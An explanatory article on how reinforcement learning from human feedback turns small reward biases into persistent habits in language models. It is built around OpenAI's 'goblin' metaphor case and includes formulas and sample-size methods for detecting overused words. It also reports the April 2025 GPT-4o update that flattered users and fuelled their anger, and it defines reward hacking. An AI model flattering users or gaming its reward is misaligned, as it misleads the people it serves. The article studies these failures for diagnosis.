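# Reward-model artifacts in language models: how they persist and how to detect them

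## What a reward artifact is and how training produces one

A reward artifact is a habit that a language model learned because its training scores happened to favour it, though no one intended that. Ordinary training can produce one even when it works as designed. Some artifacts are broad, such as a tendency to flatter the user. Others are narrow, such as a single word that appears in answers where it isn't needed. For example, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traced the habit to a training score meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style.

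### The stages of training

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and this repeats until the response is complete. Every whole response therefore has a probability too, usually a tiny one. Training changes these probabilities in stages.

Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. This gives the model its vocabulary, general knowledge and fluency. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. It already has some rate of use, high or low, for every word that could later become a habit.

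In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model to imitate example responses. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe was standard around the time ChatGPT appeared, used about 10,000 examples. He gives a figure of about a million for Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, with most of the examples generated by other language models.

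Next, developers collect preference data. A person or another AI model sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of his online course, Lambert gives the example of two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering, the other refers vaguely to light and "stuff", and the annotator picks the first. The data record the choice but not the reason for it. If the winning responses also tend to be longer or to contain a certain phrase, no single pair shows that the annotator chose the response for its quality rather than for those features.

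Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a single number. The usual method borrows a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two scores fixes the chance that one response beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that an annotator is equally likely to choose either. A gap of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring response a 52.5% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 0.5 gives it about a 62% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

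Reinforcement learning (RL) then uses the scores to train the model. The model writes responses to a set of prompts (each response is a rollout), the reward signal scores them, and an update makes the higher-scored responses more likely and the lower-scored ones less likely. The signal can come from a reward model, a second language model acting as judge, or a program that checks whether a maths answer is right. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it combines several signals, that their relative weights shape the final behaviour, and that each new signal "has its quirks".

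Developers usually repeat these stages. To train its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek filtered responses from a model near the end of its RL into an SFT set of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned on that set, and then ran RL again. According to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many such rounds.

### Artifacts and the other explanations for a word

A habit is a reward artifact if the reward signal scored responses with the habit higher than comparable responses without it, and the developers did not intend this. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models that learned story-writing from a self-verification signal, in which a model grades its own kind of output, inserted unrequested non-English tokens into their stories. A measure of repeated word sequences also rose from 11.51 for the starting model to 13.58 after this training. A different reward set-up, which used a training curriculum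 and compared pairs of responses, lowered the measure to 7.52, so the repetition came from the particular reward and not from RL itself.

Researchers often classify such results as reward hacking, which means earning a high score without the quality the score should measure, or as over-optimisation, in which further gains in the score make the real quality worse. A reward artifact can be milder than either. For example, an answer about tax law may still be good even if it includes an irrelevant mention of a goblin.

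That stray word has several other possible causes, and an investigator has to rule them out before blaming the reward.

The simplest cause other than training is an explicit instruction. Developers and operators can place a system prompt before the conversation, often out of the user's sight, and one line in it can change every response. Lambert gives the example of a system prompt that tells a chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate. A user who saw only the replies might well suspect that training caused the style. Lambert makes a similar point about 2023 chat models that refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process. Many people blamed RL, but the system prompt and the surrounding deployment also played a part.

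An intended persona is harder to distinguish from an artifact. If a developer trained or prompted a model to be whimsical, odd metaphors are expected. But a developer can intend a style without intending any particular word. OpenAI, for example, wanted playfulness but did not intend the goblins and other creatures that came with it.

The pretraining text may also be responsible. If a word became popular online before the developers gathered their data, the model will use it more, even if no reward favored it. OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread mentions of goblins fairly evenly across ChatGPT's responses, but it found them concentrated under one personality setting.

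The conversation itself can also explain why a model mentions a creature. A user planning a fantasy game gives the model a reason to mention goblins, and a question about ponds gives it a reason to mention frogs. When OpenAI searched its training data for other overused creatures, it judged most uses of "frog" to be legitimate.

More than one of these causes can affect the same model. Pretraining sets the word's starting rate, and the reward then multiplies it.

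### How a small reward becomes a habit

Reward on its own would push a model to an extreme. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that a model trained only to maximise reward ends with all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, and that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to a response y, p(y) for the probability after training, and r(y) for the reward. For any one prompt, training then tries to maximise

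average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the responses that the trained model writes. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to increase its reward.

The best p follows in a few steps. Adding a little probability to a response y raises the average reward in proportion to r(y), and it raises the penalty in proportion to β × (log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1). At the optimum the difference between the two must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would still improve the total. So r(y) − β × log(p(y)/p₀(y)) equals some constant, and solving for p(y) gives

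p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a standard result. The proof in *EXACT* (2026) adds that the solution is unique for any β above zero. Korbak and colleagues read it as a form of Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. It also underlies the method of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so a quirk in the pairs can produce a habit by that route too.

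The formula multiplies the starting model's probability of writing a response by a factor that grows with the response's reward, so a response the starting model would never write stays at zero probability whatever its reward. A rare response can become common if its reward is high enough relative to β.

In an example with invented numbers, the starting model uses a certain word in 1 of every 10,000 responses, β is 0.1, and the reward signal gives responses with the word a small bonus over otherwise equal responses. The odds of the word appearing then rise by a factor of exp(bonus/β). The table gives the results. It also gives the chance that a response with the word would beat an otherwise equal one without it in a paired comparison, if the bonus is a gap in Bradley-Terry scores.

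| Bonus for the word | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses with the word | Chance of winning a paired comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.027% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 1.5% | 62% |
| 1.0 | about 22,000 | 69% | 73% |

An annotator who chose the version with the word 62 times out of 100 would seem to have only a mild preference for it, yet that preference takes the word from one response in 10,000 to about one in 70. The odds of winning a comparison are exp(bonus), and RL with β = 0.1 multiplies the word's odds of appearing by the tenth power of that number. Some error in reward-model scores is normal. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found biases in all five of the strong reward models it tested.

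A β of 0.1 is not an extreme choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that human ratings were poor at β values of 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02, a bonus of 0.1 would multiply the odds by 148. The comparison is loose because the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between projects.

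Repeated training compounds the effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that k rounds of RL with the same reward, each measuring the penalty from the latest model, are equivalent to one round with β divided by k. In the invented example, five rounds with a bonus of only 0.1 would bring the word to 1.5% of responses. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but repeated rounds did better on the true reward than a lower β did.

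The example assumes that responses with the word earn the same reward as the others apart from the bonus, and that training reaches its optimum. In practice, a word comes with other features, such as a joking tone or a longer sentence, that also affect the reward. Real training does not reach the optimum either. The common RL algorithms only approximate the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. A run that stops early will usually leave the word below the rate in the table.

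RL can only reward what the model writes, so an uncommon word may appear too rarely for the bonus to have any steady effect. InstructGPT's RL stage used about 31,000 prompts, so at one response per prompt, a word that appears in 1 in 10,000 responses would appear in about three responses per pass. A prompt that invites playful language raises the starting rate, so more responses can earn the bonus. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so the formula cannot predict whether a habit will stay confined to the prompts that earned the reward.

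### Why nobody notices

During training, developers see the reward rise, as it should. In the invented example with a bonus of 0.5, the word adds only about 0.007 to the average reward, which would be too small to notice in the noise of a training curve. Nothing in the RL stage has failed. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between defining the wrong target and failing to reach the target, and this kind of artifact comes from defining the wrong target.

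Tests after training are no more likely to catch it. The usual sign of a bad reward is that the score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured this by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgement and optimising against an imperfect copy with RL. But a stray word may not lower quality by the measures developers use, since the maths is still right and the code still runs. Some evaluations also share the reward model's bias. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), scores on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, were highest at the lowest β tested, probably because the reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences. If a judge's preference for a phrase produced the habit, the habit will raise scores on a test with the same judge.

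People who test the model by hand read too few responses to notice the pattern. If the word appears in 1.5% of responses, someone who reads fifty has about an even chance of seeing it at all, and a single odd metaphor wouldn't alarm them.

Even a conspicuous habit can reach users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert offers the intuition that RL will always optimise whichever objective is easiest to move. The offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour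 felt slightly off, but no launch test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout and, now that it knew which habit to look for, said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

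## The goblin case, from first complaint to repair

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, but these measure flattery and could not have caught the next habit its users noticed. From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI looked into this twice before it found a cause, and published its account in *Where the goblins came from* on 29 April 2026. Most of the evidence comes from private training runs and users' conversations, so outsiders can check the company's reasoning and arithmetic but not its data.

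### The first complaints

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. Users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics, which are words or phrases that keep recurring with little relevance to the conversation. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for both words to be included in the check. After the launch, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often.

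So "goblin" became 2.75 times as common and "gremlin" about one and a half times as common. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A 175% rise could, for example, take a word from 2 responses in a million to 5.5 in a million, which nobody would notice, or from 2 in a hundred to 5.5 in a hundred, which many people would. The company did not find the level especially alarming at the time and returned to the question a few months later.

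The timing alone does not show that a reward was responsible. In its launch announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), OpenAI advertised the most-used version of the model as "now warmer". A model that chats more casually will probably use more casual words, even if no reward favours any particular one. "Goblin" rose by a much larger percentage than "gremlin", which hints at something more specific than a change of tone. But if "goblin" started out as the rarer word, a small absolute rise would also give it the larger percentage.

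ChatGPT had also used both words well before GPT-5.1. The language blogger Ace Linguist reported in *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) that "gremlin" appeared in a chat with GPT-4o on 23 November 2024, and then often in March and April 2025. "Goblin" first appeared in the blogger's chats on 27 March 2025, in a conversation that no longer loads but probably also involved GPT-4o. The words seemed to come up when the blogger wrote casually. They never came up in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the blogger always addressed in an authoritative voice.

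Ace Linguist suspects, but admits to guessing, that the words came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves gremlins and goblins. OpenAI reportedly made deals in 2024 to train on content from both sites. One person's chat history can't show how fast the habit grew, because it doesn't include a count of the chats without the words. It does show that GPT-5.1 did not introduce them, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the pattern may have started earlier. An early start fits the mechanism in the previous section, with internet text setting the starting rate and a reward later increasing it.

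### The Nerdy personality

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next model in this case, on 5 March. That month, according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, some users complained that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation". OpenAI's staff also saw the rise, and this time they compared responses by the personality the user had chosen. ChatGPT offers several personalities in its settings, each with a system prompt that sets the tone.

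Creature words were especially common under a personality called "Nerdy". The prompt OpenAI published for it described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". It instructed the model to show passionate enthusiasm about truth, knowledge, philosophy, the scientific method and critical thinking, to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and to tackle weighty subjects without self-seriousness. It also described the world as complex and strange, and added that "its strangeness must be acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed".

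This text mentions no creatures, although OpenAI left out two passages that could contain one. The prompt encourages the model to be whimsical, which explains part of the habit, as OpenAI acknowledged. It does not explain why the model used goblins rather than some other whimsical image.

Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The remaining 97.5% of responses produced the other 33.3% of mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

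(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, responses under the Nerdy setting mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses under the other settings. A gap that wide rules out a broad internet trend as the main cause. But a third of all mentions came from other settings, so the habit wasn't confined to Nerdy.

The ratio also puts a rough ceiling on the unpublished rates. If every Nerdy response had mentioned a goblin once, only about one in 78 of the other responses (1.3%) could have done so. The true rate was presumably lower, so the people who saw goblins in almost every conversation were probably Nerdy users or people whose own way of writing prompted the model to use the word.

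OpenAI also charted how mentions of "goblin" changed under each personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking to compare with. The last column of the table restates each percentage as a multiple.

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
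| Efficient | fell | less than 1 |
| Professional | fell | less than 1 |

The order is roughly what the names suggest, with the most playful personalities at the top and the most businesslike at the bottom. The prompts alone could explain that order, but the size of the Nerdy increase is hard to explain that way. If the 78-fold gap describes GPT-5.4, and mentions outside Nerdy rose by about the same factor as in Default, then Nerdy responses under GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often as the rest (78 × 1.64 / 39.8 ≈ 3.2). If mentions in the other responses rose faster than in Default, the earlier gap was somewhat wider, but still far below 78-fold.

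Most of the gap therefore opened between two versions of the model. OpenAI has not said whether the wording of the Nerdy prompt stayed the same over that period. If it did, the change must have come from training. The calculation also assumes that the chart compares rates and not raw counts, which would rise if more people chose the setting.

### The reward audit

OpenAI already suspected the part of its training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions, because of the way "goblin" had become more common from one release to the next. To test this, the investigators used Codex to compare RL rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither word. They looked at how the two groups scored on each reward signal.

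The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Comparing responses to the same task matters because some tasks invite creatures and also earn high scores for unrelated reasons. A comparison across tasks would mix the effect of the task with the effect of the creatures.

OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, of which 16 would be positive. If the signal had no preference and each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more of the 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets and the same percentage, that probability would be even lower. The investigators looked at more than one reward signal, which makes it likelier that one would stand out by luck. But this signal was for the personality in which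 the creatures were already concentrated, so luck is not a convincing explanation.

The percentage measures how often the reward favoured the creature words, not how strongly. In the previous section's invented example, bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5 had very different effects on a word's frequency, but this kind of audit would count both as positive. OpenAI wrote that it had "unknowingly" given "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors, but it published no average difference in score. It also did not describe the other 23.8% of datasets, where the reward may have been neutral or favoured responses without creatures.

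It is also unclear whether responses scored higher because they mentioned goblins. The reward was supposed to favour playful writing, and a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful than average in other ways, so its jokes and tone could have raised the score instead. RL would make the word more common in either case, since it raises the probability of the whole response, but the right repair depends on the cause. If the reward scored the word itself too highly, developers could correct that error and keep the rest of the signal. If it favoured playfulness in general, any reward for the same style might bring back the creatures or produce some other whimsical habit. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by replacing only the goblin in a response and scoring both versions. OpenAI has not reported such a test.

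The company has not said what kind of signal it was either. A reward model trained on human preference data could have learned the preferences of a few annotators, and a judge model could have added its own bias.

### Mentions without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, so the audit did not explain why other users were seeing goblins. OpenAI then tracked how often the two words appeared during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose in samples with the prompt, they rose "by nearly the same relative proportion" in samples without it. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to responses without the prompt.

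Equal relative growth can look unequal on a chart of raw rates. In a hypothetical example, a word rises from 1% to 10% of responses under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% elsewhere. Both rates grow tenfold, but a person reading samples from the second group would hardly notice the change. Transfer could naturally produce this pattern. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training that makes it more likely to write "goblin" in general would multiply the word's odds by a similar factor everywhere, in addition to any existing differences between prompts.

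A cause that affected every prompt would also produce parallel curves. For example, another reward signal in the same run might have favoured whimsical language, or the mix of training examples might have shifted. A direct test would be to train the model with and without the Nerdy reward, keeping everything else the same, and check whether the run without the reward still shows a rise in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI did not report such a test. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a paper from outside the company, describes a laboratory version of the goblin habit and uses the opening of the Nerdy prompt as one of its prompts.

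The figures from released models also fit poorly with proportional transfer. If the habit had grown by the same factor everywhere, it would have increased about fortyfold under the Default personality, as it did under Nerdy, but it increased by 64%. Two differences could reconcile these figures with the training curves. The curves may cover one part of one model's training, whereas the released models differ by everything OpenAI did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, some of which may have reduced the habit outside Nerdy. Training samples without the Nerdy prompt may also differ from ordinary users' conversations. OpenAI discussed neither possibility. The evidence supports its claim that the habit spread beyond the prompt, but how far it spread is quite uncertain.

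### The feedback loop

OpenAI proposed a loop to explain why the habit kept growing from model to model, which transfer within one training run does not account for. In this loop, developers reward a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to contain a distinctive word, so the word becomes more common in the model's rollouts. The developers then use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model trained on them more likely to write the word. Reusing the outputs as preference data could have a similar effect.

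This is plausible because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the entire example, including the metaphor in an otherwise good response. The reward need not be involved at that stage, so restricting it to the Nerdy prompt would no longer keep the habit from spreading to other prompts.

OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, the successor to GPT-5.4, and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which the model overused too. Counting only the two words that the safety researcher had reported would therefore have underestimated the habit.

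The search found examples that could have fed such a loop, but it does not establish how much the loop contributed. OpenAI did not report how many of these examples there were, what share of the data they made up, or how many came from Nerdy rollouts. Some may have been harmless replies to people who had asked about fantasy games.

### The repairs and GPT-5.5

In mid-March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking began using creature words less often. OpenAI attributes the drop to the withdrawal, and the arithmetic supports this. If responses that would have used Nerdy had instead mentioned goblins at the same rate as the rest, total mentions would have fallen to 34% of their earlier level (33.3 / 0.975). This required no retraining. The withdrawal removed the prompt that most reliably drew out the habit but left in place whatever the model had learned.

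OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the investigators found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet creature words were more common in its responses than in GPT-5.4's. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether the comparison is with GPT-5.4 before or after Nerdy was withdrawn. The rise would be much more striking if it was before, when creature words were more common.

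This is the best evidence from released models that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, since no GPT-5.5 user could select it. It is weaker evidence for the feedback loop, because GPT-5.5 may have gone through RL with the old reward signal as well as fine-tuning on the contaminated examples, and either could have raised the rate.

OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. As a stopgap, the company added a line to the instructions Codex gives the model, banning talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless the subject is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the line on 28 April. OpenAI later published a command that removes every line containing "goblins" from the instructions before starting Codex, so users could see how the model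 behaved without the ban.

The ban covered only Codex. Users who ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to autonomous agents, still saw creature words. The Indian Express, in *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem*, quoted one user who said the model "can't stop speaking of bugs as 'gremlins' and 'goblins'". Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, published a plot of creature-word use across GPT models and noted that it had added no instruction against such words.

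### What outsiders guessed and tested

The line in Codex's instructions became public shortly before OpenAI explained it, so people outside the company had about a day to guess at the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected some of their guesses. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that a few human raters might have liked goblin imagery and that training gave their feedback too much weight. Andy Ayrey suggested that the habit came from heavy RL on programming, because engineers often call puzzling faults "cursed", and that it then spread into general speech.

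The post also reported about an hour of tests on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, mostly with ten tries per model for each question. When asked for a creature beginning with G through the API, OpenAI's interface for programmers, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Only GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" without a system prompt, in five of ten tries. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-5.5 answered "gorilla" three times, "giraffe" once and "gecko" once. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. No model produced more than one goblin in ten responses to an open question about fantasy and adventure.

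The poster took this as evidence against a reward artifact, because one would have shown up in such tests. The explanation the poster leaned towards was a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. After OpenAI published its findings, a line was added to the post conceding that Alexander seemed to have been right. He was right that feedback in training was responsible, though OpenAI has never said that the preference came from human raters.

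The tests found so little partly because a request for a single word gives the model no occasion to write a metaphor, and OpenAI's staff saw the habit in metaphors. The answers may instead reflect which G-words the model tends to produce in a guessing game. GPT-5.2 led on that measure, although GPT-5.4 used "goblin" far more in conversations. The sample was also too small to detect a rare habit reliably. Even at the 1.3% ceiling calculated above for GPT-5.4 outside Nerdy, a set of ten responses would contain a goblin only about one time in eight. One commenter on the post, who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and then told it that the goblins were welcome, reported seeing them in every other turn.

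### The record since the repairs

GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI changed its training process, so it can't be used to test whether the changes worked. A test would require counting goblin mentions in a later model's output and comparing them with those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same kinds of conversation. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, and OpenAI has not released a follow-up to its April figures. Even if mentions fell clearly in those models, it would be unclear which change was responsible, because OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data at the same time.

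## Measuring unprompted use of a word

The result of comparing goblin mentions across releases depends on what the investigator counts, the baseline for comparison and the number of responses from each model. Impressions alone aren't enough. For example, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes ChatGPT swearing but gives no count, so a reader can't tell whether the model had changed or only the journalist's chats had.

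### Defining the habit

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, define a verbal tic as "a recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". This wording comes from the current version, dated 1 October 2026, which is a literature review with no new model responses. The paper first appeared in April as *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*, with a partly different list of authors and an abstract that described tics as repetitive, formulaic patterns that pervade a model's output. When a measurement is credited to the paper, it helps to check which version it came from.

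The newer definition is stricter because repetition alone no longer counts as a tic. Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether a word is overrepresented compared with text of the same genre, and whether it expresses a necessary distinction. In practice, two people can read a random sample of the responses that contain the word, without knowing which model wrote each, and mark whether replacing it with a plainer word would lose anything. For example, if they judge 20 of 100 sampled uses necessary, the investigator reduces the count by a fifth. Each release needs its own sample, since the share of necessary uses can change between releases.

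Researchers also need to settle the counting rules in advance, because the rules can greatly change the total. In *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Vals AI, a company that benchmarks language models, searched 2,655 runs of Thinking Machines' model of that name for swearing. A run is one attempt at one task by a model working as an agent, taking many steps and using software tools. Vals counted variants such as "fucking" but excluded the programming language "brainfuck" and a gene called "FucK". It accepted "wtf" only as a whole word, which ruled out the text encoding WTF-8. It also left out censored spellings. In one run the model wrote "F*CK" 787 times and the full word five times, so including the censored form would have more than tripled the total for all 2,655 runs.

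The 316 uses of "fuck" came from 50 runs, and 241 of them came from two runs in which the model got stuck in a loop. The share of runs that contain the word (1.9%) is a much steadier measure than the number of uses, because a single malfunction can't dominate it.

### Baselines and prompts

Comparing a model's output with human writing shows whether the model overuses a word. The human writing should match the output in genre and topic, and it should predate the spread of chatbots. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Text from that year already contains some of the models' overused words, so a comparison with it would understate the overuse.

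Comparing a model with an earlier release shows when the habit grew, but only if the investigator knows exactly which model produced each response. The model's name may not be enough to identify it. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model on 25 September 2026 with a version meant to repeat itself less, but kept the name that programmers use to call it. Tests of "MiMo-V2.6-Pro" run a day before and a day after the replacement would have been tests of different models. Saving every response with its date makes it possible to trace such a change.

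The base model's use of the word reflects pretraining alone, so any difference in the finished model comes from the later training stages combined. Because a base model does not reliably answer questions, the investigator has to give both models the opening of a text to continue. Developers seldom release the base versions of their leading commercial models, so outsiders can mostly make this comparison only with open models.

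The prompts should give no reason to use the word but should cover the contexts in which people have seen it. Formal prompts would probably have missed the goblins in Ace Linguist's casual chats. Each model release should answer the same prompts under the same settings, and the investigator should split the counts by prompt and task.

An overall rate can hide large differences between tests. In Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026), a follow-up that covered 102 models, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 8.2% of its runs, more than any other model. On ProgramBench, where the agent must rebuild a program from its executable and a description of what it does, the model swore in 133 of 198 runs (67%). It swore in 134 of its other 3,049 runs (4.4%). The overall rate describes neither group and would rise if Vals ran more of ProgramBench.

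### How many responses a comparison needs

Rare words need very large samples. Suppose, with invented rates, that a word appears in 2 of every 100,000 responses from one release and in 5.5 of every 100,000 from the next. This is the same 175% rise that OpenAI reported for "goblin". The investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (its significance level). With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of responses needed from each release is roughly

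n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the numerator is 7.84 × 0.000075 and the denominator is 0.000035², which gives about 480,000 responses per release. The table shows the same calculation for other invented rates.

| Rate in the first release | Rate in the second | Responses needed from each | Expected responses with the word |
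|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 5.5 in 100 | about 460 | 9 and 25 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 5.5 in 1,000 | about 4,800 | 10 and 26 |
| 2 in 100,000 | 5.5 in 100,000 | about 480,000 | 10 and 26 |
| 2 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | about 3.9 million | 78 and 118 |

In the first three rows, the investigator needs about the same number of responses that contain the word, but must collect more responses in total when the word is rarer. The last row shows a 50% rise, close to the one OpenAI reported for "gremlin". Detecting it takes eight times as many responses as detecting the 175% rise from the same starting rate. A company can search millions of its users' conversations, but an outsider who pays for every response usually cannot collect that many, and may do better with playful prompts that raise the word's rate without mentioning it. The result then holds only for playful prompts.

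The formula assumes independent responses, but several responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other. If each prompt gets ten responses and the correlation between them is 0.05 (again invented), the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05, to about 700,000. Using more prompts with one response each avoids this.

If a word never appears in n responses, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For example, if "goblin" appears in none of 1,000 responses, the model could still use it in up to about one response in 330.

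### Finding words nobody has thought to check

OpenAI's first count covered only two words, which a researcher had happened to notice. A more systematic search compares how often each word appears in two bodies of text and lists the largest differences. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, developed an early version of this method for scientific English.

They began with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and measured how often each word appeared per million words each year. About 7,300 words rose by a statistically significant amount between 2020 and 2024. Many of them, such as "omicron", had obvious explanations. The two authors separately went down the list from the largest percentage rise, removing words that events or scientific advances could explain, and stopped when they had kept 50.

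A word's rise in published abstracts doesn't prove that a chatbot caused it. "Mash", for instance, had become ten times as common in PubMed, but ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it. So the study had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and then write a new abstract of about 200 words from each summary. This produced 9,953 machine-written abstracts on the same subjects as the human ones, which made them a closely matched baseline. Words that ChatGPT used significantly more often than the human authors went on a second list.

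Twenty-one words were on both lists. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words, "underscores" from 4.50 to 45.19 and "intricate" from 6.22 to 44.22. The method counts each form of a word separately, so "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" account for four of the 21, and the list contains fewer distinct habits than words. The method can also find only words that had already spread into published papers. Authors who noticed an out-of-place word such as "goblin" in a draft abstract would presumably have deleted it, so the method would miss it.

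Checking the list by hand is slow and depends on judgement. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) replaces that step with two automatic scores, one that identifies overused words and one that estimates how much of the overuse comes from training on human preferences.

Counting single words can miss a preference that shows up in phrases. Scientific American compared three-word sequences in responses from ChatGPT and Gemini and found "high blood sugar" 25 times in ChatGPT's and 158 times in Gemini's. ChatGPT preferred "glucose". Few people would think to search for either wording. Both are also normal English, so a difference between models is only a possible tic until someone has checked how the wording fits its context.

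Another approach is to ask models for a word directly. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time. This method needs few responses, but as with the LessWrong tests, models may not overuse the same word in ordinary writing. Agreement among so many models also suggests a shared cause, such as similar pretraining text, more than a quirk in one developer's reward.

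There is probably plenty left to find. Sun, Yin and colleagues, in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five models had written a text. The score shows that each model's writing is distinctive, but not which words make it so.
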